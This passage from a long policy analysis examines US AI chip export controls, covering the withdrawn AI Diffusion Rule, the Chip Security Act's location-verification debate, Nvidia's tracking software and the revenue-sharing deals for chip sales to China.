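The companies had a better case on data-centre chips with ordinary uses. An Nvidia source told The National that the rule would cover chips for health care and scientific research. BIS controlled hardware by its computing power, not its use, so the limits covered even the A100, a chip from 2020. The White House (2025) answered that the "overwhelming majority" of orders were small enough to need no licence. Those orders may have made up a much smaller share of chips, since one cloud company can order more chips than a thousand universities do. The exception for small orders also excluded sales through distributors, on which small buyers often depend. The chip association noted that a company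 might need a licence to repair chips abroad, because BIS had exempted their development and production but not their repair.

### Security

Nvidia's weakest claim was that the rule would "do nothing to enhance U.S. security". Even Microsoft, while campaigning against the caps, said the data-centre standards would help reduce the risk of diversion to China. The middle tier was also a sensible place to look for diversion, since Megaspeed and the six other companies that BIS blacklisted in November 2026 over the risk of diversion were all there.

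The narrower claim that the caps added little to the standards is much stronger. If a data centre in Poland is secure, it is not obvious why its hundred-thousandth chip is more dangerous than its first. BIS answered that quantity matters because training the most advanced models takes very large clusters. Sullivan also gave an economic reason, which was to keep such training in America and its closest allies so that the capacity did not move offshore as chip and battery production had. His reason supports Finkle's suspicion that the "anti-China" label did not describe the whole policy.

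The small-order exception also left a gap. Each eligible buyer could receive about 1,700 H100s a year, so a smuggler with ten front companies could in principle have ordered 17,000. Exporters had to collect a certificate from each buyer and tell BIS about shipments equivalent to more than about 200 H100s, which would have given investigators some information. Glueck argued, probably correctly, that the biggest data centres use too much power to hide, but smugglers can divert chips in smaller quantities.

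### The withdrawal

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. It called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler replacement, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. It also said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. The research company Kharon noted at the time that these reasons matched the industry's criticisms, and that BIS had issued new guidance aimed more narrowly at China's access to chips.

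The companies had access. Huang met Trump early in the year, with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick present. The chip association filed its comment a month early so that the administration would have time to use it. Two weeks later, Representatives Rich McCormick and Scott Franklin sent Lutnick a letter urging him to withdraw the rule or change it fundamentally (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). They objected that the rule applied "regardless of cluster size or use case", almost exactly the association's phrase.

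None of this proves that lobbying caused the decision. Trump had other reasons to drop his predecessor's rule, and he was courting Gulf governments that disliked it. UAE officials raised chip exports at the White House in March. The European Commission had objected on the day the rule was published that it restricted some EU members. MeriTalk reports that Senator Ted Cruz told a hearing he had opposed the rule for months. The companies most likely supplied arguments to an administration already inclined to accept them. They may have affected the timing and wording more than the outcome.

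### What replaced it

The simpler worldwide rule had not appeared by early December 2026. In October 2025 the Commerce Department launched the American AI Exports Program, which, according to the law firm Baker Botts, selects and promotes packages of American AI technology for sale abroad. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) invited companies to submit proposals between April and June 2026. The programme shares the old rule's aim of spreading American technology, but promotes exports rather than capping them. According to the website 3DTested, the department denied reports in March 2026 that it would bring back the Diffusion Rule, and called the rule "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". Most of the Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations until the remote-access rule of November.

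Officials also began to control AI models without a published rule. In June 2026 a private letter from BIS restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the company took the model offline (Schneider, *Emergency Pod*, 2026). Canadians were among those cut off. The Diffusion Rule had put Canada in the most trusted group and set no new limits on using models online. Microsoft had asked for a better rule in 2025, but by the summer of 2026 it faced a less predictable system. A month after the letter, Smith told Fortune (2026) that the United States now had "regulation without transparent or complete rules", and that businesses could not plan without rules.

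### A flawed rule or any rule

This campaign does the chip companies more credit than any of their others. They signed their statements and used the official comment process. Independent critics at Brookings, CSIS and the Cato Institute also disliked the rule, as did governments friendly to the United States. Nvidia exaggerated, but officials could check its claims against the rule's text and answer them the same day. If a chip reached a weapons laboratory because BIS dropped the caps, the officials who dropped them would bear most of the responsibility for that decision.

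A company can oppose a rule openly and still have a bad aim. One useful test is whether it would have accepted the rest of the rule if BIS had fixed the flaws the company complained about, for example by moving Poland into the first tier, raising India's cap and spending a year consulting. A company that would still have objected after every fix was opposed to having any rule. Nobody can run this test, so the best evidence is which parts of the rule the company said it would keep.

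Microsoft passes the test easily because it named the parts of the rule worth keeping and asked for more money to enforce them. It had a commercial interest in those parts, but the test concerns what an objection is aimed at, not whether its motive is pure. Oracle does fairly well because Glueck accepted controls on AI for weapons of mass destruction and on the development of the most advanced models, and proposed that officials concentrate on very large data centres and their customers. But he dismissed worries about diversion as unfounded, and his alternative would have missed small smuggled shipments.

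The chip association suggested substantive fixes, such as using the existing country groups in export law. It also wanted officials to check whether foreign products could make a control ineffective. This check is sensible in itself, but it could block almost any control if officials accept a weak substitute as comparable.

In Nvidia's statement, Finkle identified no part of the rule worth keeping. Finkle praised the government for refraining from "dictating the design, marketing and sale of mainstream computers" and looked forward to a return to the policies of the first Trump administration. This is only weak evidence that Nvidia would have opposed any effective rule, because a company has no duty to draft an alternative for its regulator, and a short statement on the day of publication is a poor place for one. Nvidia's response to a measure without the flaws it had complained about would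 be better evidence. Senator Cotton introduced such a bill in the same month that BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule. The bill did not cap exports to friendly countries and was meant only to show where exported chips had gone.

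## The Chip Security Act and the objections to tracking chips

Senator Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make exporters of advanced AI chips check where the chips end up. Nvidia has declined to endorse it, and chipmakers' trade associations have opposed it. Nvidia has argued most forcefully in public against remote shut-offs and secret backdoors, which the bill does not require. Objections about security and foreign customers' trust apply to the bill, but they are somewhat weaker now that Nvidia makes some of its customers run tracking software.

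### What the bill requires

The bill, as Cotton introduced it in the U.S. Congress, gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days after enactment to require location verification for the chips it covers, meaning a technical or physical check that an exported chip is where its owner says it is. The requirement applies before anyone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so it would not apply to chips already abroad unless they changed hands or crossed a border. According to CSIS, the bill does not cover consumer hardware.

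Eight members of the House, four from each party, introduced a matching bill on 15 May. They wanted to stop smugglers from getting controlled chips into China, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The lead sponsors are Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed computer chips.

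The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a redraft from July 2025, extended the deadline from 180 days to a year. It also required chips to be "secured by" security mechanisms rather than "outfitted with" them, which leaves more room for checks that happen outside the chip. That same month, the White House told agencies in its AI Action Plan to explore location verification. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a hawkish Washington think tank, backed the bill in March 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute text by 42 votes to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). Congress may still attach the legislation to this year's defence bill.

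The bill now lets exporters comply by sending inspectors to the data centre, relying on a company's attestation that it still has the chips, or using a signal from the chip itself. Only the signal needs a network connection, which some secure data centres don't have. Exporters would also have to tell the government if they obtained credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip.

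The bill's clause on disabling chips would prevent officials from using the bill to demand a kill switch, but it would not ban kill switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says in its publication *The Chip Security Act* that the bill "explicitly forbids" them. The clause it quotes says only that nobody may read the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (A geofenced chip stops or slows down by itself when it leaves an approved area.) A manufacturer could still add a kill switch, and officials could still seek one under another law.

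### How a timed message locates a chip

The most discussed technical method for verifying a chip's location uses the time a message takes to travel. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes it with the help of Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). A trusted server at a known place sends a message to the chip. The chip digitally signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, which proves that this particular chip replied. The server measures how long the exchange took.

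No signal in an optical fibre travels faster than light does in glass, about 200,000 kilometres per second. The message has to go out and back, so the chip can be no further away than this:

Maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres of the server. A cautious inspector would use the speed of light in a vacuum, which no signal can exceed, and get a limit of 1,500 kilometres.

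Suppose a company in Johor, the part of Malaysia next to Singapore, has bought chips, and a server in Singapore times their replies. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres away, so a reply from there through a cable would take at least 20 milliseconds. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore rules out both Hainan and the Chinese mainland, which is farther away. The method has much less room for error in Hanoi, which is only about 130 kilometres from the Chinese border. A server there would need a reply within about 1.3 milliseconds to show that a chip had not crossed the border.

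Real messages are slower than the limit because cables take detours, network equipment adds delays, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. These delays can only make a chip seem further away than it is, so a slow network can make an honest owner fail the check but cannot help a distant chip pass it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the method can place a chip within about 50 miles. That requires a reply in 0.8 milliseconds, which is optimistic unless the server is close by.

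Good coverage therefore needs many servers. IAPS estimates that 100 to 500 would be enough, at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The update to the chips' built-in software might cost less than $1 million. These are small sums for the industry. The upper figure of $12.5 million would buy about 300 chips at the $36,000 to $50,000 each implied by the Action Fund's estimate of what smugglers moved in 2024.

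### What a location check leaves unknown

A chip that responds from Johor on Monday may be on a ship by Friday, so the server has to check repeatedly. A chip that does not respond may be in China, but it may also be broken, switched off or still in its box, so a missing response only helps an investigator decide where to look first. That is still very useful to BIS, which has few investigators. Grunewald says smugglers typically import chips legally through a shell company in a country such as Malaysia, relabel them and ship them on, after which the company disappears. With regular checks, the chips would have to keep responding from Malaysia long after the sale.

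A location check also cannot identify who is using the chip. A Chinese company can rent a data centre in Johor over the internet, and every chip in it will pass the check. BIS wrote the remote-access rule of November 2026 to address this problem. The timing of a chip's reply does not reveal what the chip is computing either, which preserves the owner's privacy but prevents the check from detecting weapons work.

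The method also depends on the chip's key staying secret and its software staying intact. A government with good laboratories is more likely to break these protections than a trader is, so the checks would probably stop some kinds of smuggling and miss others, as customs inspections do. The sponsors need to show only that the checks would catch enough chips to be worthwhile, and the checks would cost little money.

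### Three features that the debate confuses

Nvidia's fullest statement on the subject is *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, an August 2025 post by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr. Nvidia was under pressure from American lawmakers, who wanted tracking, and from China's Cyberspace Administration, which PC Gamer reported had summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chips contained backdoors. The summons came soon after Washington allowed sales of the H20 to resume, and Nvidia denied that the chips had backdoors. In the post, Reber repeated the denial to Chinese buyers and told American politicians not to ask for such features.

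The post never mentions the Chip Security Act or location verification. Many readers took it as an answer to the bill anyway. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*, for example, quotes a report that Reber seemed to be addressing the bill's authors. But location checks, remote shut-offs and secret backdoors are different things:

| Feature | What it lets someone do | Does the owner know about it? | Does the bill require it? |
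|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | learn roughly where a chip is | yes | yes, though inspections or attestations can replace a signal |
| Remote shut-off | stop a chip from working | usually | no |
| Secret backdoor | get into a system unnoticed | no | no |

An engineer can build a location check, a shut-off or a backdoor without the other two. A seller can disclose a shut-off and its terms in the sales contract, while a backdoor can copy data for years without stopping the machine. However, a flaw in the location check's software could work like a backdoor.

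Reber's main argument is that if someone finds a way to abuse a control wired into a chip, the manufacturer may be unable to remove it from chips it has already sold. Security engineers try to avoid depending on any single safeguard, and a universal off-switch is a single point whose failure affects everyone. He recalls that when researchers found the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in ordinary processors, industry and governments hurried to fix them, and nobody argued for keeping either flaw for possible police use.

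He also says Nvidia would accept open software, such as diagnostic and monitoring tools, that customers run "with the user's knowledge and consent". When people compare a chip shut-off to the function that finds or wipes a lost phone, he answers that the phone's owner controls that function and can leave it off. The distinction is fair, but it makes smugglers harder to catch, because a smuggler, unlike the owner of a lost phone, doesn't want the device found and will never consent to tracking. Voluntary tracking can expose smugglers only if so many honest buyers take part that a missing chip stands out.

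### The case for and against a remote shut-off

Some lawmakers do want to disable smuggled chips. Before he introduced the bill, Foster told Reuters that he planned legislation directing regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for preventing unlicensed chips from booting up. The Chip Security Act covers only tracking. In November 2026 Foster said he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year, under which an advanced GPU would need a licence to operate, and the licence would have to be verified before the chip could connect (*Newsroom America's Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts (2026)*).

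With only a location check, American officials might learn that 500 chips are in Shenzhen, but they would have no power to seize them there, and the chips would go on working. If unlicensed chips did not start, nobody in Shenzhen would pay much for them, and the smugglers would lose their market without any arrests. Some precision machine tools are a partial precedent, because they lock themselves if anyone moves them without the maker's permission.

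But a shut-off can do great damage when it goes wrong. An attacker who gained control of it, or a mistake in a licence database, could stop thousands of chips at once. Reber lists hospital scanners and air-traffic radar among the systems that use Nvidia's processors. Many of the uses he lists, such as casino machines and game consoles, run on hardware that the Chip Security Act would not cover, but a large data centre may have a hospital or an electricity company among its customers. Foreign governments would also have to consider that Washington could threaten to switch off their AI systems in a trade dispute.

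How much of this applies depends on the design. If a chip can be switched off by an outside command, anyone who can forge that command can switch it off. A chip that needs a fresh licence every few months has no such command, but it will stop working if the licensing office closes or makes an error. In either case the government could publish the design and let independent experts test it, so Reber's argument that there is no "good" secret backdoor does not settle the question. He also compares a shut-off to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Some American lenders do fit cars bought on credit with devices that block the ignition, and borrowers have complained of being stranded. The comparison therefore shows that such controls are workable as well as why people hate them.

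On balance, Nvidia has the stronger argument for now. Nobody has shown that a shut-off for AI chips would be secure across millions of chips, and innocent customers would be harmed if it turned out not to be.

### New points of attack

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argues that requiring location checks would itself create new vulnerabilities in the chips and the systems they power. The reasoning is sound, though limited. Software that responds to outside messages can contain mistakes that attackers look for, and if every exported chip runs the same software, one mistake affects all of them. Attackers would also have reason to steal the records of where the chips are.

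Supporters reply that the danger is small because the technology already exists. Nvidia's recent chips can prove their identity to a remote computer, a function the company sells to customers who want to be sure nobody has altered their systems. A location check would use the same function and time the chip's reply. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks and funds Transformer's publisher, told Transformer that Nvidia's documents show the necessary key is already in the processors. According to CSIS, the bill also requires the Secretary of Commerce to ensure that the mechanisms do not introduce exploitable weaknesses.

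That duty is easier to write than to carry out, and software that already exists may not be safe for a new use. The objection supports testing the software, publishing how it works and letting manufacturers patch it quickly, but it supports leaving chips untracked only if testing shows that the software cannot meet a reasonable standard. An exporter worried about the network could send inspectors instead.

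The Clipper chip precedent complicates both sides' arguments. Nvidia cites this encryption chip, to which officials held a key, as proof that built-in access creates weaknesses. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund answers that Clipper was built to expose the content of communications, using special hardware and a secret algorithm, whereas a location check reveals no content and could run as published software. The Action Fund is right about these differences, but Clipper's best-known flaw was that users could keep the encryption while escaping the government's access. The researcher Matt Blaze published that flaw in 1994. Users could also find a way around a location check, which is a reason for modest expectations.

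### Property and privacy

A company that buys a server normally expects the seller to have no further say in where it goes. AI chips under licence are already an exception. The buyer may not send them to China or pass them to a forbidden user, and has often signed a certificate accepting these limits. A location check makes the limits harder to break in secret, but adds no new limit on what the owner may do with the chip, so an owner who intends to keep the promise loses little. A shut-off would take away much more, because it would let someone else decide whether the owner's machine runs.

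Tracking chips would affect individuals' privacy only slightly. A chip in a data centre does not track anyone's movements, and knowing that it is somewhere near Kuala Lumpur does not reveal what people do with it. The Action Fund points out that manufacturers already gather more revealing data, such as each chip's power use, which can show when a company is training a model. But customers agreed to share that data because they got something in return, whereas the bill would give them no choice about location tracking.

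Companies and governments have more to lose. A list of how many advanced chips each customer keeps in each building would be valuable to a competitor or a foreign intelligence service. The bill as Cotton introduced it would have let the Commerce Department keep its own record of each chip's location and user. The Action Fund calls fears of government surveillance "unfounded" because exporters would hold the data and report only suspected diversion, which is too confident a claim about that version of the bill. Congress could address most of this objection by limiting what officials may collect and how long they may keep it.

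### Foreign customers' trust

The objection that matters most to Nvidia's business is that foreign customers may refuse to buy chips that report to Americans. Transformer suggests that this is why the company treats backdoors and tracking as one problem. The two are technically different, but a minister choosing between Nvidia and Huawei may not distinguish them. If enough customers left, the United States would lose sales and know less about where the world's AI computing takes place.

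China's treatment of the H20 is some evidence for the worry. Chinese officials were asking about backdoors less than three months after Cotton introduced his bill, and according to Transformer, the bill appears to have fuelled their concerns. But this is weak evidence about the effect of tracking. Congress had not passed the bill, and the H20 had no mandatory tracking. The Chinese government also had its own reasons for steering buyers towards Chinese chips, and accusing an American supplier is a convenient way to do that, whatever the supplier puts in its products.

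Buyers in Malaysia, India or the Gulf are a better test, because they can choose and mostly want the best chips. Supporters of the bill argue that tracking would help these buyers. Officials who cannot tell which chips have been diverted tend to restrict sales to a whole region, as the AI Diffusion Rule did with its caps. Tracking would give them less reason to turn down an honest customer. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, from the Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) makes a conservative case for the bill, arguing that the United States does not know where its most strategically important chips go.

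This is a good argument, and chipmakers who hated the caps might have welcomed it. But nothing in the bill obliges BIS to relax any control in return for tracking, so a customer could end up with both tracking and the controls. Even so, the trust objection gives companies a reason to ask for that exchange, but they have mostly asked for delay.

### Nvidia's own location software

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other trade groups asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the "burdensome" tracking requirements. They wanted a full review of feasibility and standards before any legislation. In March 2026 the association still opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

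By then Nvidia had announced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, which it presented in December 2025. The tool lets customers monitor how their chips perform across several data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country the chips were in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling. Using it was optional at first. By early November 2026 Nvidia had reportedly made joining a monitoring programme a condition of official partner status for cloud providers in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

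The requirement for foreign neoclouds followed on 30 November. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool is free. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool uses data about the server and delays in communication to judge whether a chip is in an authorised place. The use of delays follows the principle of the timed message. Nvidia also created the post of compliance chief, who will answer to both Huang and the board, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*.

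The software is strong evidence against the claim that tracking is infeasible. Foster recalled that when his office privately discussed the bill's technical demands with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it, so we have only Foster's word for the quotation. But the Action Fund also quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop", and the company has since developed them.

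The trust objection is also weaker because Nvidia itself imposed location reports on foreign customers, which was a large risk if they would abandon chips that report their location. Nvidia can answer that customers trust a supplier more than they trust the US government, and that it can change a contract faster than Congress can change a law. The difference between supplier and government is real but shrinking. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang promised senators at the December hearing that Nvidia would share information about possible diversion with the government.

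Fleet Intelligence can only partly substitute for the bill. The tool covers a small part of the millions of AI chips Nvidia has sold. The new requirement applies to companies that rent out computing power abroad, but the typical smuggler Grunewald describes is a shell company or distributor that never runs a data centre. The bill would apply to any covered chip before export, regardless of who bought or made it. Nvidia can also drop its requirement when public attention moves elsewhere.

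Inspections alone would not be enough either. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after visits to its data centres, where staff seemed not to want the inspectors to look at some of the boxes. The visits gave Nvidia grounds for suspicion, but the customer could still keep some boxes closed. If the chips had reported their locations, the inspectors could have compared those reports with what they were allowed to see.

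### Tracking as a first step

Opponents can still argue, with some evidence, that tracking will lead to shut-offs. Foster wanted both from the start and has announced a bill for shut-offs. CSIS notes that the Chip Security Act postpones more invasive measures, such as slowing a chip down, until after a feasibility study, and Cotton's original text directed officials to examine ways of changing how an illicitly acquired chip functions. The clause on kill switches limits what officials could then demand, but a later Congress could repeal it.

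This is a reason to make the limit firmer, for instance by requiring a new vote in Congress before officials impose any feature that disables chips, but it is a poor reason to reject location checks, because Congress could pass a shut-off law without first passing a tracking law. Reber's August 2025 arguments about single points of failure will be just as strong against Foster's next bill. The remaining objections to the Chip Security Act itself are that the software needs testing, the government should hold little of the data, and some smugglers will get past the checks.

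A company could reasonably have pressed all three points while supporting the bill's aim. The industry's conduct looks less reasonable because the bill had already moved towards its position. By July 2025 the redraft had doubled the deadline and loosened the wording about what a chip must carry, yet eight months later the Semiconductor Industry Association was still suggesting that complying might be impossible. Nvidia's record is more mixed. It apparently gave Foster honest technical answers, and it built a tool that does much of what he wanted, but in public it argued mainly against kill switches.

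## The revenue-sharing deals for sales to China

In August 2025 the US government began asking Nvidia and AMD for a share of their revenue in return for letting them sell AI chips in China. It asked for 15% on weaker chips at first, and by December for 25% on much stronger ones. The first arrangement was probably unlawful. The second has a firmer legal basis, but a House committee reports that Nvidia's top lawyer gave officials edits that Chinese buyers had made to the draft security conditions.

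### The 15% arrangement

On 14 July 2025, three months after officials began requiring licences for the H20 and MI308, Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant its licences. AMD soon made a similar announcement. BIS did not change any rule, so licences were still required, but officials were now willing to grant them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology, and he linked the decision to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. Neither reason addressed the concern about a Chinese supercomputer that officials had raised in April.

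In August, Trump then asked Nvidia for a share of the revenue. He said he had first asked Huang for 20% and Huang had bargained him down to 15%. AMD accepted the same share for the MI308. The deal divided Congress, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators* (Brown, 2025).

Very little of this was in writing. BIS issued licences, and officials told Nvidia they expected 15% or more of the revenue. Nvidia told investors that month that the government had published no regulation requiring the payment, and warned them that the request could lead to lawsuits.

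### The H200 and the 2026 licence rule

Huang wanted to sell China a better chip than the H20. On 3 December 2025 he met Trump and then Republican senators, and he told reporters that Nvidia could not "degrade" its chips for China because buyers there would not accept them. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, skipped the meeting, saying he did not consider Huang an objective source on whether to sell chips to China. Five days later Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25%, and he offered AMD and other chipmakers the same terms.

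| Chip | TPP | Memory | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 256 GB | 6.0 TB/s |

One H200 has the computing power of 6.7 H20s, and more than three times the 2023 limit of 4,800 TPP. Unlike the H20, it is good at training models as well as running them. It was a generation behind Nvidia's best when Trump approved it, but it was better than any chip Nvidia had been allowed to sell in China since the controls began.

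BIS put the decision into a rule on licence reviews, published in mid-January 2026. The rule made applications eligible for case-by-case review if the chips had a TPP under 21,000 and a memory speed under 6,500 GB/s. BIS fitted the TPP limit to existing chips, setting it less than 1% above the MI325X's TPP. In 2023, Nvidia had instead fitted its chips to the limits.

To qualify, an applicant has to show, among other things, that:

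- its sales to China will not delay orders from American customers;
- the chips it sends to China will have at most half the total TPP of the same product sold for use in the United States;
- the buyer checks its own customers and will not put the chips to military use;
- an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chips.

J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) quotes the Commerce Department as describing these as "significant additional national security-related requirements". The first requirement is more about American supply than national security. The limit of one half is generous for a product that sells well at home.

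The laboratory test also gave the government a way to collect its share at customs. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a chip that has to go to an American laboratory before it goes to China becomes an American import. The day after BIS released the rule, Trump put a 25% tariff on a narrow class of imported chips that included the H200 and the MI325X, and exempted chips for American data centres. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) calls this route through customs a loophole in the ban on advanced chips.

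### What BIS approved and Nvidia sold

Companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000 of them between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Tencent and its subsidiaries could buy 150,000 chips, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it believes have ties to the Chinese military. Some approved buyers were added to the list only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

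Even if all the approved chips were H200s, the weaker of the two models, their combined TPP would be about 13.9 billion. That is more than 17 times what a country such as Poland or India could have received with ordinary licences over three years under the AI Diffusion Rule, which the same administration had dropped.

Shipments were slow to follow. Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by late February 2026, a senior Commerce Department official testified (Bloomberg Law, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports" so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). At the end of August, Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre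 revenue*, 2026).

Sales then rose sharply for a short time. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). That was about 2% of the $115.8 billion in revenue Nvidia reported for the quarter. By mid-November it had stopped shipping these chips to China. Some of them may never have reached a Chinese data centre, because H200s were piling up in Hong Kong while Beijing held back import approvals, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (2026).

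The companies' sales figures give a rough idea of what the government was due:

| Sales in China | Revenue | Share at the agreed rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20, August–October 2025 | about $50 million | 15%, or about $7.5 million |
| AMD MI308, October–December 2025 | about $390 million | 15%, or about $58 million |
| Nvidia Hopper chips, August–October 2026 | $2.4 billion | 25%, or about $600 million |

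The last column shows calculated amounts, not recorded payments. The government never published a rule for the 15%, so the companies may have paid less than that or nothing. Customs officers charge a tariff on a chip's declared value at import, which can be lower than its final price.

### The legal objections

Under the US Constitution, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State," and the Supreme Court has applied the ban strictly. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it struck down a harbour charge on exports of 0.125% of a cargo's value. The court held that the government may charge exporters for a service, but the charge has to match their use of it, and a cargo's value is a poor measure of a ship's use of the harbour. A charge of 15% of revenue doesn't correspond to any service.

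The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also forbids any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. The government could argue that Nvidia and AMD were to pay on later sales, not for having their applications considered. That is hard to reconcile with Trump's own account, in which the 15% was the price of his approval.

In August 2025, White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt said the Commerce Department was still working out the deals' legality and mechanics. The government had better arguments available. A chip shipped straight from TSMC's factory in Taiwan to Shanghai has not left any American state, so the constitutional ban on export taxes may not cover it. This argument is strong, but it doesn't address the ban on licence fees. The government could also argue that the companies agreed to pay. But a company that cannot sell without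 a licence has little freedom to refuse, and courts are wary of officials who make people give up a constitutional right to get a benefit.

A court may never review the first arrangement, because Nvidia, the obvious plaintiff, preferred keeping 85% of the revenue to getting none.

The 2026 tariff is much better designed. The Constitution allows duties on imports, and Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. But sending the chips through an American laboratory weakens the argument about Taiwan, because they now leave an American state on their way to China. The tariff also applies only to chips that leave the country again, as an export tax would. Under American customs law, importers usually get back most of the duty on goods they re-export, so the government keeps its money only by withholding that refund. And if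 an H200 bound for Tencent threatens American security, it does so because it is going to China, not because it spends a few days in an American laboratory. A court would probably uphold the tariff if it looked only at the form, but might not if it looked at the substance.

### A regulator that takes a share

The ban on licence fees saves exporters money, but it also keeps payment out of a decision that is supposed to be about danger. If the H200 would help a Chinese weapons laboratory, it will help just as much after Nvidia has paid the tariff. There is no security reason to charge for a harmless chip.

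Under both chip deals, the government gets paid only if it approves the sales. This differs from two other ways that governments take money from industries they regulate. American drug companies pay fees towards the review of their medicines, but they owe the application fee whether or not officials approve the drug. Governments also tax alcohol, but every brewer owes the same tax under a published law, and governments still close bars that serve children.

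The sums are too small to tempt the Treasury much. The federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, so $600 million covers about 45 minutes of spending. The government also had a financial interest in Nvidia before either deal, because it taxes the company's taxable profit at 21%. The larger temptation is probably political, because a president who has publicly announced a deal and its price will not want to hear from an export official that the chips are too dangerous to send.

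Some evidence suggests that such pressure existed. Kessler pushed his staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to people with knowledge of the matter quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Stanciuc relates that two of them said he sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections. A BIS spokesperson replied that licensing decisions involve consultation among several agencies. Both accounts can be true, because an official can consult other agencies and then overrule them. The revenue share need not be the reason he pushed his staff, since he would have faced much the same pressure if Trump had promised the sales without it.

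BIS cleared about a quarter of the chips that companies asked for. Stacy Rasgon, a chip analyst at Bernstein, took this as a sign that officials were not granting requests "willy nilly", in remarks quoted by Inquisitr. The refusals are some evidence of real scrutiny, but weaker evidence than the ratio suggests, because companies that expect officials to cut their requests have a reason to ask for too much. Nvidia applied to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone, and Tencent got permission for 150,000 chips, which is still a very large number.

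In November 2026 the government tightened the controls with the rule on remote access, which the investment bank Jefferies expects could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year. A government that simply did what Nvidia wanted would not have issued that rule. But the rule left the government's own revenue alone. It restricts arrangements such as a Chinese company renting Nvidia chips in Malaysia, from which Washington gets no 25% share, and still allows the sales through American customs, from which it does. Four days after BIS announced the rule, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that older Nvidia chips going to China needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). He may well be right about the older chips, but his department receives the money from their sale,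 which makes it harder to take his word for it.

### Teter and the draft conditions

Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, oversees its legal, lobbying and compliance work, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Faces US Congress as CEO Deflects Scrutiny* (2026). On 2 December 2026 members of Congress questioned him in private for more than nine hours. That night the Republican majority of the House Foreign Affairs Committee published its own summary, *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026).

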